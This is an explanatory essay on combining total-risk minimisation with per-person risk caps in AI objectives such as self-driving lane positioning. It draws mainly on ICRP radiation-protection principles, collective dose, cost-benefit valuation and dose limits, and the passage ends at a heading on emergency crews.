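# Combining Total Risk Reduction with Limits on Each Person's Risk in AI Objectives

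## Total risk, individual risk and the rules of radiation protection

When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane, leaving more room for the cyclist means leaving less for the lorry. AI systems that steer cars, route traffic or allocate medical care make many choices like this, which move risk from some people to others. The designers of such a system can have it minimise the total risk, cap the risk to any one person, or do both. Radiation protection, which guards workers and the public against harm from X-rays and radioactive material, has done both since the 1970s.

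At least three people are at risk when the car overtakes. The illustrative figures below give each person's chance of death or serious injury per ten million passes.

| Position in the lane | Cyclist | Car passenger | Lorry driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 60 | 10 | 1 | 71 |
| Middle | 25 | 20 | 2 | 47 |
| Close to the lorry | 10 | 60 | 5 | 75 |

The cyclist is safest in the third position, and the people in the vehicles are safest in the first. The middle position has the lowest total risk but is not the safest for anyone. Waiting behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone would take longer and add some risk of a rear-end collision, so it belongs in the table as a fourth row with its own risk distribution.

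Engineers have been writing such choices into software for more than a decade. Dolgov and Urmson (2013), in *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, a patent assigned to Google, describe a car that keeps a larger side distance from large trucks, cyclists and pedestrians than from a slow-moving car. The car gives each distance a weight, and must keep some distances but may break others. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, applied this sort of policy to a car in the middle lane with a truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving towards the small car lowers the expected harm, presumably because a crash with a small car is less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would then have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have consented to this transfer of risk.

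Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios to compare a car that minimized only its own risk with one that also counted the risk to others. The second car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7% higher, and the risk to other road users was 8.4 to 22.3% lower. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so the figures could differ in real traffic. The direction of the shift is still informative, because the same collision harms a cyclist far more than the people inside a car. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) warns that a planner that ignores this difference can leave weaker road users with the higher risks.

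### Individual risk and total risk

Individual risk is the probability that one given person suffers a stated harm over a stated period. The harm and the period both need stating: a cyclist's chance of dying during one overtaking manoeuvre is tiny next to the same cyclist's chance of some injury over a year. Total risk is the sum of the individual risks of everyone affected. If person *i* has individual risk *p*ᵢ and there are *n* people, the total is

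R = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This sum equals the expected number of people harmed. If each person counts as 1 when harmed and 0 otherwise, the expected value of that person's count is *p*ᵢ. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the harms are linked. Forty passengers in one coach, each with a risk of one in a million, therefore have the same total risk as forty people in separate cars who each face that risk, although a coach crash could harm many passengers at once.

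Risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the product of an event's probability and its magnitude. Goodall gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, or one expected death. This total risk is compatible with very different individual risks. If the same 10,000 neighbours would die in any meltdown, each of them has a risk of one in 10,000. If the deaths would fall at random among a million people, each has a risk of one in a million.

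The option with the lowest total risk can leave one person with a high risk. Suppose a system routes delivery vans through a district of ten streets, with one person living on each. It can send nearly all the vans down the first street, the shortest route, or spread them over all ten, which adds distance. The numbers, again illustrative, are chances of injury per 100,000 in a year.

| Plan | Resident of the first street | Each of the other nine | Total |
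|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate the vans | 50 | 1 | 59 |
| Spread the vans | 8 | 8 | 80 |

Across 100,000 districts of this kind, the concentrated plan would injure 21 fewer people a year on average. But residents of first streets would face fifty times their neighbours' risk and suffer 50 of every 59 injuries. A system that minimizes total risk would choose this plan no matter which resident bore the higher risk, because moving a risk from one person to another does not change the total.

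A cap on individual risk has the opposite weakness. A cap of 10 per 100,000 rules out the concentrated plan and permits the spread one, but it also permits a careless plan that puts all ten residents at 10, for a total of 100. The cap gives no reason to prefer a risk of 8 to a risk of 10, since both are within it.

Some driving software combines the two concerns in a single score. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) adds a penalty for large differences in risk between road users to their average risk, which discourages reducing the total by shifting risk onto a few people. For a fixed group of people, the average and the total rank the options identically. The rankings can differ when an option adds people, because adding many people at low risk lowers the average but raises the total.

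### Dose and the linear no-threshold model

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity whose recommendations are the basis for virtually all national regulation of radiation. Its rules use dose as a proxy for risk because inspectors can measure or calculate dose.

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in tissue, measured in joules per kilogram. Some kinds of radiation do more biological damage per joule than others, and some organs are more prone to radiation-induced cancer. The ICRP therefore multiplies the absorbed dose in each organ by a factor for the kind of radiation and a factor for the tissue, then adds up the results over the whole body to get the effective dose. The tissue factors sum to 1. Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv), and 1 Sv equals 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), or 100 rem in an older unit. Effective dose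 describes an idealized "Reference Person", averaged over ages and sexes, so it is better suited to planning than to judgements about a particular worker.

Radiation does two kinds of harm. A high dose can kill or disable so many cells that a tissue stops working properly. These injuries appear only above a threshold dose and worsen as the dose rises past it. The ICRP judges that no tissue shows a clinically relevant loss of function at absorbed doses up to about 0.1 joules per kilogram. The second kind, called stochastic effects, occurs by chance and includes cancer. Radiation can mutate the DNA of a single cell, which may give rise to a tumour years later. A larger dose makes the cancer more probable but not more severe. Stochastic effects also include heritable disease in the offspring of exposed people, for which the evidence comes from animals.

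The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that the added risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no dose free of risk. If *d* is the dose and *k* a constant, the added risk is

r = k × d.

The ICRP puts *k* at around 5% per sievert, counting cancer and heritable effects together. At that rate, one millisievert adds a risk of about 5 in 100,000, and ten millisieverts add ten times as much. The 5% measures "detriment", which also accounts for how lethal a disease is and how many years of life are lost to it, so treating it as a plain probability is an approximation.

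Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To estimate the risk at low doses from high-dose results, the ICRP halves the risk per unit of dose, which it calls a broad judgement. At about 100 mSv and below, the data are too uncertain to establish how risk changes with dose. The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold. The ICRP defends the linear model as plausible and prudent, but concedes that it is unlikely to be verified beyond doubt. The rules therefore rest on a model that is both a scientific hypothesis and a policy choice.

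### Why limits alone stopped being enough

The first international recommendations, in 1928, protected medical staff by limiting the hours they worked with radiation sources. The ICRP later estimated that this allowed about 1,000 mSv a year. A "tolerance dose" for workers followed in 1934. The National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* gives it as 0.2 roentgen a day (the roentgen is an early unit of X-ray exposure). The name reflected the belief at the time that the body could tolerate a dose below some threshold without harm.

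If radiation doses below some threshold carry no risk, a dose limit set below that threshold is sufficient on its own. Everyone who stays under the limit has an individual risk of zero, so the total risk is also zero. Cutting a worker's dose from half the threshold to a tenth of it would cost money without reducing anyone's risk.

By 1954 there was evidence against the assumption. Researchers had found an excess of malignant disease among American radiologists and the first signs of excess leukaemia among the survivors in Japan. That year the American advisory body, the National Council on Radiation Protection, replaced the tolerance dose with a "maximum permissible dose" and, according to the National Academies, acknowledged the linear no-threshold model as its guiding philosophy. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) describes the transition to the model as lasting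 from 1954 to 1972.

Under the linear model, a limit *L* still bounds each person's added risk at *k* × *L*. Total risk grows with each person exposed, and for *n* people it can reach *n* × *k* × *L*. Suppose two plants each have 1,000 workers and a limit of 20 mSv a year, the average the ICRP now recommends for workers. If every worker at the first plant receives 19 mSv in a year, the model gives a total risk of 0.95, or about one expected case of serious harm from that year's work. If every worker at the second receives 2 mSv, the total is 0.1. Both plants obey the limit, so a regulator with no other rule has no grounds for asking the first to reduce its doses.

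Reducing the total dose cannot replace a limit on each person's dose either. Suppose one experienced fitter can finish a repair alone and receive 30 mSv, while a team of four slower fitters would receive 10 mSv each, or 40 mSv in total. On the linear model, risk is proportional to dose, so sending the lone fitter also gives the lower total risk. But it concentrates that risk on one person, the same fault as in the plan that sends all the vans down one street. An individual limit below 30 mSv would rule it out.

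Because that multiplier is constant, planners can use the sum of doses, called the collective dose, as a stand-in for total risk and weigh reductions against their cost. The ICRP accepts the sum for comparing protective measures. It rejects multiplying trivial doses by huge populations to predict cancer deaths, because uncertainty about the effects of low doses makes the result too uncertain to be useful.

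Once advisers treated every dose as carrying some risk, they needed a rule for doses below the limit. In 1954 the ICRP recommended making every effort to reduce exposure "to the lowest possible level". Read literally, that would mean giving up X-rays. The ICRP changed the wording to "as low as practicable" in 1959, to "as low as readily achievable" in 1966, and in 1973 to "as low as reasonably achievable", with economic and social considerations taken into account. The 1973 phrase gave the rule its usual name, ALARA.

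### The three principles

Publication 26, which the ICRP issued in 1977, put numbers on the risk of stochastic effects for the first time and joined the rule about reduction to the rule about limits. It set out three principles, and Publication 103 (2007) retains them:

- Justification: any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
- Optimization: the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses should all be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and societal factors.
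- Dose limits: one person's total dose from all regulated sources in planned situations should stay within the recommended limits, medical exposure of patients excepted.

Justification comes first. The ICRP asks for a positive net benefit to society overall, but says the benefit need not reach each individual. A justified power station can therefore expose some neighbours to a risk and give them little in return.

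The principle of optimization addresses total risk. Optimization means comparing ways to reduce the doses of everyone exposed by a source, such as a reactor or an X-ray department. It is broader than minimizing the sum of those doses, because it also takes into account the cost of protection, and the principle's wording includes the size of individual doses.

Dose limits cap the total dose one person receives from all regulated sources. They do not apply to patients' medical exposure, because a limit could block a useful diagnosis or treatment, and because the patient who takes the risk also receives the benefit.

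The division between total risk and individual risk became less clear in 1990. After estimates of radiation risk rose, the ICRP used Publication 60 to lower the limit for workers and put more weight on dose constraints, which restrict in advance the dose that one source may give to one person. It did so because it considered the economic and social judgements made during optimization likely to produce inequity. Optimization therefore includes a constraint on each person's dose from a single source, while a separate limit applies to their dose from all regulated sources together. *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection* (Cho, Cantone and colleagues, 2018) explains such individual restrictions as a matter of justice, intended to prevent anyone from carrying an unfair burden of risk.

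In these terms, a car that compares positions in its lane makes a source-related assessment, because it is one source weighing the risks to the people around it. The counterpart of a dose limit would apply to the total risk one cyclist bears from every passing car over a year, a figure no single car has. Radiation regulators face a similar difficulty. The ICRP acknowledges that they can rarely assess a person's total exposure from all sources and have to compare an approximation with the limit, especially for members of the public.

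## Measuring and reducing the total: collective dose

To reduce total risk, the operator of a reactor or an X-ray department can add up individual doses into a collective dose and weigh it against cost. If person *i* receives dose *d*ᵢ, the collective dose of *n* people is

S = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The unit of collective dose is the person-sievert ("man-sievert" in older documents). A hundred people who receive 10 mSv each have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert, and so do a thousand people who receive 1 mSv each.

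Under the linear model, the constant *k* factors out of the total risk:

R = k × d₁ + … + k × dₙ = k × S.

At the ICRP's risk estimate of 5% per sievert, every 20 person-sieverts give one expected case of serious harm, however the dose is divided among people. Everyone already receives some natural radiation, but each added unit of dose adds the same risk, so planners can work out the risk from one source without knowing what people receive from others.

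### The krypton-85 case

The product *k* × *S* is most disputed when the doses are tiny and the population is huge. *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory* (Sumner and Gilmour, 1995) uses an example from Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site in north-west England. In 1992 the British pollution inspectorate drafted a permit for the site's waste gases, which include radioactive krypton-85. The inspectorate estimated that one year of krypton discharges at the permitted level would give the world's population a collective dose of 123 person-sieverts.

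A collective dose of 123 person-sieverts shared among 4.5 billion people averages 27 nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) each, about 1/100,000 of a year's natural background dose. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each person's added risk is about one in 700 million. The expected total is 123 × 0.05, or about 6 fatal cancers.

The British government had described the risk to individuals as "vanishingly small". Sumner and Gilmour reply with the example of a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, yet the police should obviously stop him. The analogy is a good answer to the claim that a risk is acceptable if it is small for each person. It fits the krypton case less well, because the gunman will certainly kill someone, while the estimate of six deaths depends on the linear model holding at a dose of 27 nanosieverts.

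Officials also called such deaths notional, since nobody could attribute them to a particular person, country or time. Sumner and Gilmour answer that we have the same obligations to people even if we cannot identify them. If researchers found a genetic signature of radiation in tumours, they add, the officials' argument would fail. They also reject comparisons with the 130,000 or so people who died of cancer in Britain each year, because any number of deaths looks small beside a large enough one. They quote Bo Lindell, a former chairman of the ICRP, who thought the harm from a source should be weighed against its benefit and the effort of controlling it.

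### When to stop buying protection

Cost-benefit analysis, which the ICRP introduced in 1973, puts Lindell's comparison into money. The net benefit of an activity is

B = V − (P + X + Y),

where *V* is the gross benefit, *P* the cost of production, *X* the cost of protection and *Y* the cost of the remaining harm to health. Once the operator has settled on the activity, *V* and *P* are fixed, and the highest net benefit comes from the lowest *X* + *Y*. Analysts set *Y* equal to α*S*, where α is the money value of avoiding one person-sievert.

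Let *w* be the level of protection, such as the thickness of a shield. The planner chooses *w* to minimize

C(w) = X(w) + αS(w).

More protection raises *X* and lowers *S*. At the minimum, the derivative of the total cost is zero:

X′(w) + αS′(w) = 0, so X′(w) / (−S′(w)) = α.

The left side of the second equation is the cost of saving one more person-sievert. The planner should therefore keep buying protection while the next person-sievert saved costs less than α, and stop when it costs more. This rule finds the minimum as long as each further person-sievert costs more to save than the last, which is usually true because people tend to take the cheap measures first.

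Most real options are discrete, so the planner compares each one with the next cheaper one. *Occupational Radiological Protection*, a doctoral thesis from Gothenburg (Engström, 2025), gives an invented example of an operating theatre whose staff together receive 10 person-millisieverts a year. The figures below cover ten years, with α set at $500 per person-millisievert.

| Option | Cost of protection | Collective dose (person-mSv) | Cost of the dose | Total cost |
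|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Overhead shield | $5,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Shield and protective drapes | $20,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The shield saves 80 person-millisieverts at $62.50 each, well below α. Adding the drapes saves 10 more at $1,500 each, well above α, so the hospital should buy only the shield. Comparing buying both with buying neither would give a misleading average of $222 per person-millisievert, because the shield accounts for 80 of the 90 person-millisieverts saved. The hospital deliberately leaves the remaining 20 person-millisieverts because removing them would cost more than they are worth at α.

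### What a person-sievert is worth

To set α, economists multiply the value they place on preventing one case of serious harm by the risk of harm per sievert. The older way of valuing a case counts lost output. The European ALARA Network's *Optimization of Radiation Protection* (2019), a guidebook by radiation-protection specialists, applies this method to French figures for 2014. It multiplies the national product of €31,000 per head by the roughly 16 years of life lost to a fatal cancer and by a risk of 5.6% per sievert. The result is about €27,800 per person-sievert, or €28 per person-millisievert. This method treats everyone alike, but it values a year of life only for what a person produces and leaves out suffering and the wish to live.

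The more common method now is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Suppose 10,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their expected traffic deaths from two a year to one. Together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, although it reflects what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of a particular person's life. In these surveys, people may overstate what they would pay, and the amounts they give often don't rise in proportion to the risk reduction.

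Engström started from surveys about environmental, health and transport risks, added medical costs and lost output, and discounted the result because radiation-induced cancer takes a long time to appear. For workers, the median delay between exposure and diagnosis was 34 years in his simulations, and discounting cut the risk coefficient by about 60%. He recommends $65 to $170 per person-millisievert for workers, as an average for the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Protection that costs less than this range is a good investment, and protection that costs more is too expensive. Within the range, the decision should depend on other considerations.

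A survey about radiation itself implied a much higher α of $1,600. Engström and his colleagues wrote to 4,680 exposed health workers in western Sweden, and 718 replied. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because the typical respondent wanted ten times as much money to accept a risk as they would pay to avoid it. Engström prefers the lower range because using it means spending equally on equal risks, whatever their source.

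Nuclear utilities mostly use even higher values, which Engström puts at $890 to $10,000 in 2025 dollars, based on a survey published in 2018. Dividing α by 5% per sievert gives the implied spending to prevent one expected case of serious harm. Before any discounting, this is $1.3 to $3.4 million for Engström's range and $18 to $200 million for the utilities' range. Some utilities raise α for workers with higher individual doses, so their values do not reflect total risk alone. Their lowest values are well below $890. For example, the Japanese utility TEPCO used €44 for doses of about 1 mSv, according to the European ALARA Network.

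The choice of α can reverse a decision. Skaraborg Hospital in Sweden paid $56,000 for dosimeters that show staff their dose as they work, and expected them to reduce the collective dose by 70 person-millisieverts over ten years. That is $800 per person-millisievert, which is too expensive by the range of $45 to $450 that Engström used at the time, but cheap by the €2,000 to €3,000 that was typical of the utilities. An improved overhead shield that a vendor offered the hospital for $4,000 would have cost $1,900 per person-millisievert, because the staff in the room where it would be used received a combined dose of only 0.3 person-millisieverts a year.

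### An ALARA procedure, step by step

Cost-benefit analysis is one part of a longer procedure for keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The European ALARA Network describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Predict the doses. The analyst identifies the sources and the people exposed, estimates their individual and collective doses under existing protection, and works out which tasks and places contribute most.
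2. List the options. These include weakening the source, adding shielding, working further away, shortening the job and sending fewer people. Engineers and the exposed workers should help draw up the list, which is probably the longest part of the work.
3. Compare them. For each option the analyst estimates the dose saved and the net cost over the same period. The people who install a shield may receive a dose while doing so, and that dose counts too.
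4. Choose. Sometimes the best option is obvious. Otherwise the planner can use cost-benefit analysis or score the options on several criteria, then vary the assumptions to see whether the answer changes.
5. Review. The operator records the decision, measures the doses that people actually receive and uses any difference from the prediction to improve the next job.

Scoring can include factors that are hard to price, but the weights can decide the result. In Engström's invented example, a worker receives 11 mSv a year with no lead apron, 2 mSv with a 5 kg apron and 1 mSv with a 10 kg apron. He scores each option for comfort, cost and dose. The 5 kg apron scores best if dose counts double, but wearing no apron scores best if all three count equally.

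The procedure requires operators to show that they looked for reasonable reductions, not to reach a set dose. The reductions they find depend on the job and the available technology. Operators do not make a calculation for every decision. In the 2017 survey, utilities reported using α between one and ten times a year, for major decisions such as decontaminating a reactor's circuits.

### If risk is not proportional to dose

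This arithmetic assumes that risk is proportional to dose. If the risk at dose *d* is some other function *f*(*d*), the total risk is *f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*ₙ), which depends on how the dose is divided as well as on its sum. The table gives the expected cases in two groups that each have a collective dose of 1 person-sievert. The change at 50 mSv is only for illustration.

| Assumed risk | 1,000 people at 1 mSv | 10 people at 100 mSv |
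|---|---|---|
| 5% per sievert at every dose | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| None up to 50 mSv, then 5% per sievert | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10% per sievert up to 50 mSv, then 5% | 0.1 | 0.075 |

Sharing a job among more workers reduces the expected harm if there is a threshold, but increases it if the slope is steeper at low doses. The collective dose is the same in every cell, so it does not reflect these differences.

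Nuclear workers offer some of the best evidence on the question, because they receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues followed 309,932 of them in France, Britain and the United States for the INWORKS project, and reported the results in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (2023). The average worker had accumulated about 18 milligrays (mGy). The gray is the unit of absorbed dose, and for the radiation in this study one gray is about one sievert. By the end of the study, 28,089 workers had died of solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and related diseases.

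The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, so a worker with 100 mGy would have a rate about 5% higher than a similar worker with no occupational dose. Smoking is unlikely to explain this, because the increase was still 46% per gray without lung cancer, and deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes, showed no clear link with dose. Richardson and colleagues describe their estimate as larger than those used to set current radiation protection standards. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, finds in *INWORKS* that the results are comparable to those for survivors of the atomic bombings. Both can be right, since the ICRP halves the survivors' risk per unit of dose before applying it to low doses.

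A straight line fitted the whole range of doses reasonably well. A curve that flattened at higher doses fitted slightly better, but the improvement could be due to chance. Richardson and colleagues then repeated the analysis for lower ranges of cumulative dose.

| Range of cumulative dose | Increase in solid cancer deaths per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
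| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The results are evidence against a threshold as high as 50 mGy, and weak evidence that the linear model may understate the risk of low doses. Below 20 mGy, they are compatible with harm, no effect or a benefit.

The steeper slope may have other causes. British government guidance from April 2026, *INWORKS2*, notes that early badges were less reliable and that early workers accumulated larger doses. Workers also have to stay healthy to stay in the job long enough to build up a high dose, which can make high doses look safer than they are. Workers hired later did show a higher risk per unit of dose than those hired earlier. The apparent flattening also disappeared when the researchers left out lung cancer. *INWORKS2* concludes that it is premature to abandon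 the linear model.

The size of the effect varies between studies. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) found an increase of 28% per sievert in deaths from cancers other than leukaemia among 167,003 British workers, with an interval of 6% to 53%. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries found an increase of 97% per sievert. According to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, that result was no longer statistically significant when the analysts removed the Canadian workers, whose dose measurements were uncertain.

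Critics of the linear model, whose case Engström summarizes, object that researchers often treat it as the default and ask only whether the data refute it. Low-dose studies have too little statistical power to refute much, so the model survives. The critics argue that researchers should start by assuming no effect. This is a fair complaint about method, but the INWORKS analysis does test for an effect and finds one between 0 and 50 mGy. Critics also argue that DNA repair does not scale linearly with dose. But a single track of radiation can break both strands of DNA close together, and cells often repair such breaks badly, which is a reason to expect some risk at any dose.

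Others believe that low doses are beneficial, an idea known as hormesis. Some studies have found less cancer in places with more natural radiation. But *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* acknowledges that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. It also describes Misasa, a Japanese spa area known for its radon, a radioactive gas. An early report found low cancer mortality there, but a later one found no difference between residents with high and low radon levels at home.

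The risk from krypton depends on the slope of the dose-response curve just above natural background. Almost any smooth curve is close to straight over an interval of 27 nanosieverts, so summing the doses would still be valid, but the right coefficient might be higher than 5% per sievert, or zero. The workers' badges measure doses on top of background, so this is the slope at the lowest doses in INWORKS, where the estimate is least precise.

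### Comparing options and predicting deaths

Because of this uncertainty, the ICRP warns against predicting deaths from tiny doses summed over large populations. Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009), in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, agree that the practice is misleading, especially when the sum runs far into the future. The ICRP would rather split the population into bands, with the doses in each band spanning no more than two or three orders of magnitude, to show how much of the total comes from minute doses. Cooper and colleagues doubt that doses to the public can usually be split this way, because much of the dose comes from food and nobody knows exactly who eats what. They suggest breaking the total down by region instead, and cutting off the sum after 500 years when comparing ways to dispose of waste. They say only the differences between options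 matter for such comparisons.

One critic, Demeter, argues that the ICRP is inconsistent because it rejects hypothetical death counts yet recommends a cost-benefit analysis that relies on them. This criticism has some merit, because α depends on the assumed risk per sievert. If the true risk is half that, α should be halved too, and the planner should stop reducing dose sooner. Comparing only differences in dose does not avoid this problem, because the stopping rule needs a price for each difference. But if risk rises in a straight line with dose, the better of two measures of equal cost is the one that saves more dose, whatever the slope.

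Still, a hospital worker who receives a few millisieverts a year will build up a dose of the size that INWORKS studied, while 27 nanosieverts is about 700,000 times smaller than 20 mSv. The ICRP can reasonably trust the calculation more for the hospital worker. But uncertainty about the effect of tiny doses does not justify counting the deaths they cause as zero. A planner who thought the krypton equally likely to cause six deaths or none should expect three.

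### What an AI system would need

An AI system that estimates each person's probability of harm can add the probabilities, because their sum is always the expected number of people harmed. Radiation planners add doses instead, so they need a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. If a driving system added up a stand-in for risk, such as metres of clearance or seconds spent close to a cyclist, it would need the same relationship between that measure and risk.

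Clearance would probably fail. In the overtaking example, moving from the first position to the middle of the lane cuts the cyclist's risk by 35 per ten million passes, and moving from there to the third position cuts it by 15. If the positions are evenly spaced, an extra metre of clearance reduces the risk more than twice as much in the first move as in the second. The constant relating clearance to risk would also differ between cyclists and people in cars. The designers would have to convert each distance into a probability for each kind of road user before adding them.

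They would also need a common unit of harm. To add deaths to broken wrists, a car needs severity weights like those built into the ICRP's coefficient. It also needs a counterpart of α to set how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one expected injury. Neither the weights nor this value can be obtained from the traffic data.

Small errors matter here, as they do for krypton. If a car underestimates the risk of each pass by one in ten million, a fleet that makes a billion passes will cause 100 more injuries than its operator expects. But crashes have identifiable victims, so the operator can compare the predicted number of injuries with the actual number and correct the model. Nobody can do this for six cancers scattered across the world. The comparison needs a great many trips, though, and even if the total is right, the predictions could be too high for some people and too low for others.

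## Setting a cap on each person's risk

Under the linear model, no dose is free of risk, so regulators cannot set the cap at a safe dose. They have to decide how much risk one person may bear, then use the assumed risk per sievert to convert that risk into a dose limit. The ICRP has used two methods to choose the acceptable risk since 1977.

### From an acceptable risk to a dose

In Publication 26 the ICRP judged that a yearly risk of death between one in a million and one in 100,000 would probably be acceptable to any member of the public. At the time it put the risk from radiation at about 1% per sievert, so the upper end of the range gave

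0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001 Sv, or 1 mSv a year.

The limit itself was higher, at 5 mSv in any one year. The ICRP expected that hardly anyone would receive that much year after year, so lifetime averages would stay below 1 mSv a year.

For workers, the ICRP took its benchmark from other occupations with high safety standards, where no more than about one worker in 10,000 dies from the job each year. Counting heritable effects as well as cancer, it put the risk at 1.4% per sievert. An average dose of 5 mSv a year then meant a risk of 7 in 100,000, within the benchmark. In practice, the average worker received no more than a tenth of the limit, so the ICRP recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year.

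The comparison with safe industries justified the workforce's average dose but not the cap, which exists to protect the worker furthest above the average. A worker who received the full 50 mSv every year would face a yearly risk of 7 in 10,000, seven times the benchmark.

### From acceptable to tolerable

By 1990 the ICRP had raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer for the general public to 5% per sievert, five times the 1977 figure. If it had kept one in 100,000 as the maximum risk to the public, the 1 mSv in the calculation above would have fallen to 0.2 mSv. Instead, it changed the criterion. For Publication 60, it estimated the effects of receiving 10, 20, 30 or 50 mSv a year over a working life, and chose 20 mSv a year as the dose whose consequences were "just tolerable", meaning just short of unacceptable.

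The new dose limit for workers was lower, but the ICRP estimated that a working life at 20 mSv a year carried a higher chance of death from radiation than it had calculated for 50 mSv a year from the 1977 data.

A 1983 report from Britain's Royal Society, cited by the ICRP, described a continuing yearly risk of death of one in 100 as unacceptable. It said an imposed risk of one in 1,000 "could hardly be called totally unacceptable" if the person knew about it, got some commensurate benefit and understood that everything reasonable had already been done to reduce it. At a risk of 5% per sievert, a dose of 20 mSv carries a risk of one in 1,000. A cap at this level therefore makes sense only alongside a duty to keep reducing the risk below it.

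The ICRP set the public limit at 1 mSv a year. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiological protection* (1994) identifies two arguments for this limit. The first is that the estimated harm from a lifetime at that dose would probably not be intolerable to the individual. The second is that natural background radiation, excluding radon, varies by about 1 mSv a year from place to place without observable harm in large populations. The second argument is weak because studies of such small differences in dose would probably miss a real effect.

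The Dutch government kept to the older method. Its 1990 policy capped the yearly risk of death at one in 100,000 from all regulated sources together and one in a million from any single source. The government converted these caps into doses of 0.4 and 0.04 mSv a year, assuming a risk of 2.5% per sievert. The Health Council notes that the ICRP's risk estimate would have given 0.2 and 0.02 mSv.

The policy aimed to give people equal protection from radiation, chemicals and industrial accidents. The Health Council objected that equal probabilities of death do not guarantee equal protection, because the harms differ. Radiation-induced cancer mostly kills late in life, for example, whereas an explosion kills people of any age. The Council also considered the probability of death too narrow a basis for deciding what risk is tolerable. This is true, but if the probability is fixed, anyone can recalculate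 the permitted dose when the science changes. A judgement of tolerability is harder to check, and the ICRP used one to accept most of a fivefold increase in estimated risk.

### The limits in force

The ICRP kept the limits of Publication 60 when it revised its recommendations in 2007. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses the same limit for the public but a higher one for workers.

| | ICRP | United States | Yearly risk at the ICRP limit (5% per sievert) |
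|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 50 mSv a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Public | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year | 1 in 20,000 |

A typical chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv, according to Fortune (2026), so the public limit equals about ten of them. Separate limits for the skin and the lens of the eye guard against injuries that appear only above a threshold dose.

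The NRC declined to adopt the lower limit for workers in 1991, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 it rejected its own staff's proposal to prepare a reduction. It says that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits. This suggests that a lower limit would prevent little harm, but also that it would cost most employers little.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting employers give a worker up to 100 mSv in one year, if the total for that year and the previous four stays within 250 mSv. It describes the yearly limits as fractions of a lifetime total, so a worker with low past doses could safely receive more later. The linear model supports this, since risk in that model depends on the sum of the doses. The ICRP also averages over five years, but a single year at 100 mSv would use up its entire five-year allowance.

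### Why the number depends on the person's role

The ICRP allows a radiation worker twenty times the dose of someone who lives near the plant. The worker chose the job and earns a living from it, and the employer has to provide training and monitor doses. The neighbours, who include children, did not choose the exposure and do not wear badges to measure it. They already face the risks of their own jobs, and their exposure may last their whole lives. The ICRP adds restrictions for pregnant workers because the fetus is in the same position as a member of the public.

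Some patients remain radioactive for a time after treatment, and the people who look after them receive a dose. The ICRP says the public limit should not generally apply to informed caregivers. American rules let a doctor allow a visitor to receive up to 5 mSv, and the NRC has granted some hospitals exemptions that allow caregivers up to 20 mSv. Its 2026 proposal would make 20 mSv the standard limit for a caregiver for each course of treatment and keep 5 mSv for other visitors. The NRC argues that caregivers are usually relatives or friends who knowingly consent to a temporary exposure, and that their presence may be essential to the patient's wellbeing.

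Patients have no limit because they receive the benefit themselves. That reason doesn't hold when a doctor orders an unnecessary scan, and then only the principle of justification protects the patient.

By the same reasoning, a self-driving car might accept a higher risk for its own passenger, who chose the trip and benefits from it, than for the cyclist it overtakes. The software would need information about each person's role as well as the size of their risk.

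### Emergency crews and the Fukushima limit

In an emergency, the ICRP lifts the dose limits for informed volunteers who are saving lives or trying to prevent a catastrophe. The ordinary limits apply again to workers who clean up afterwards.

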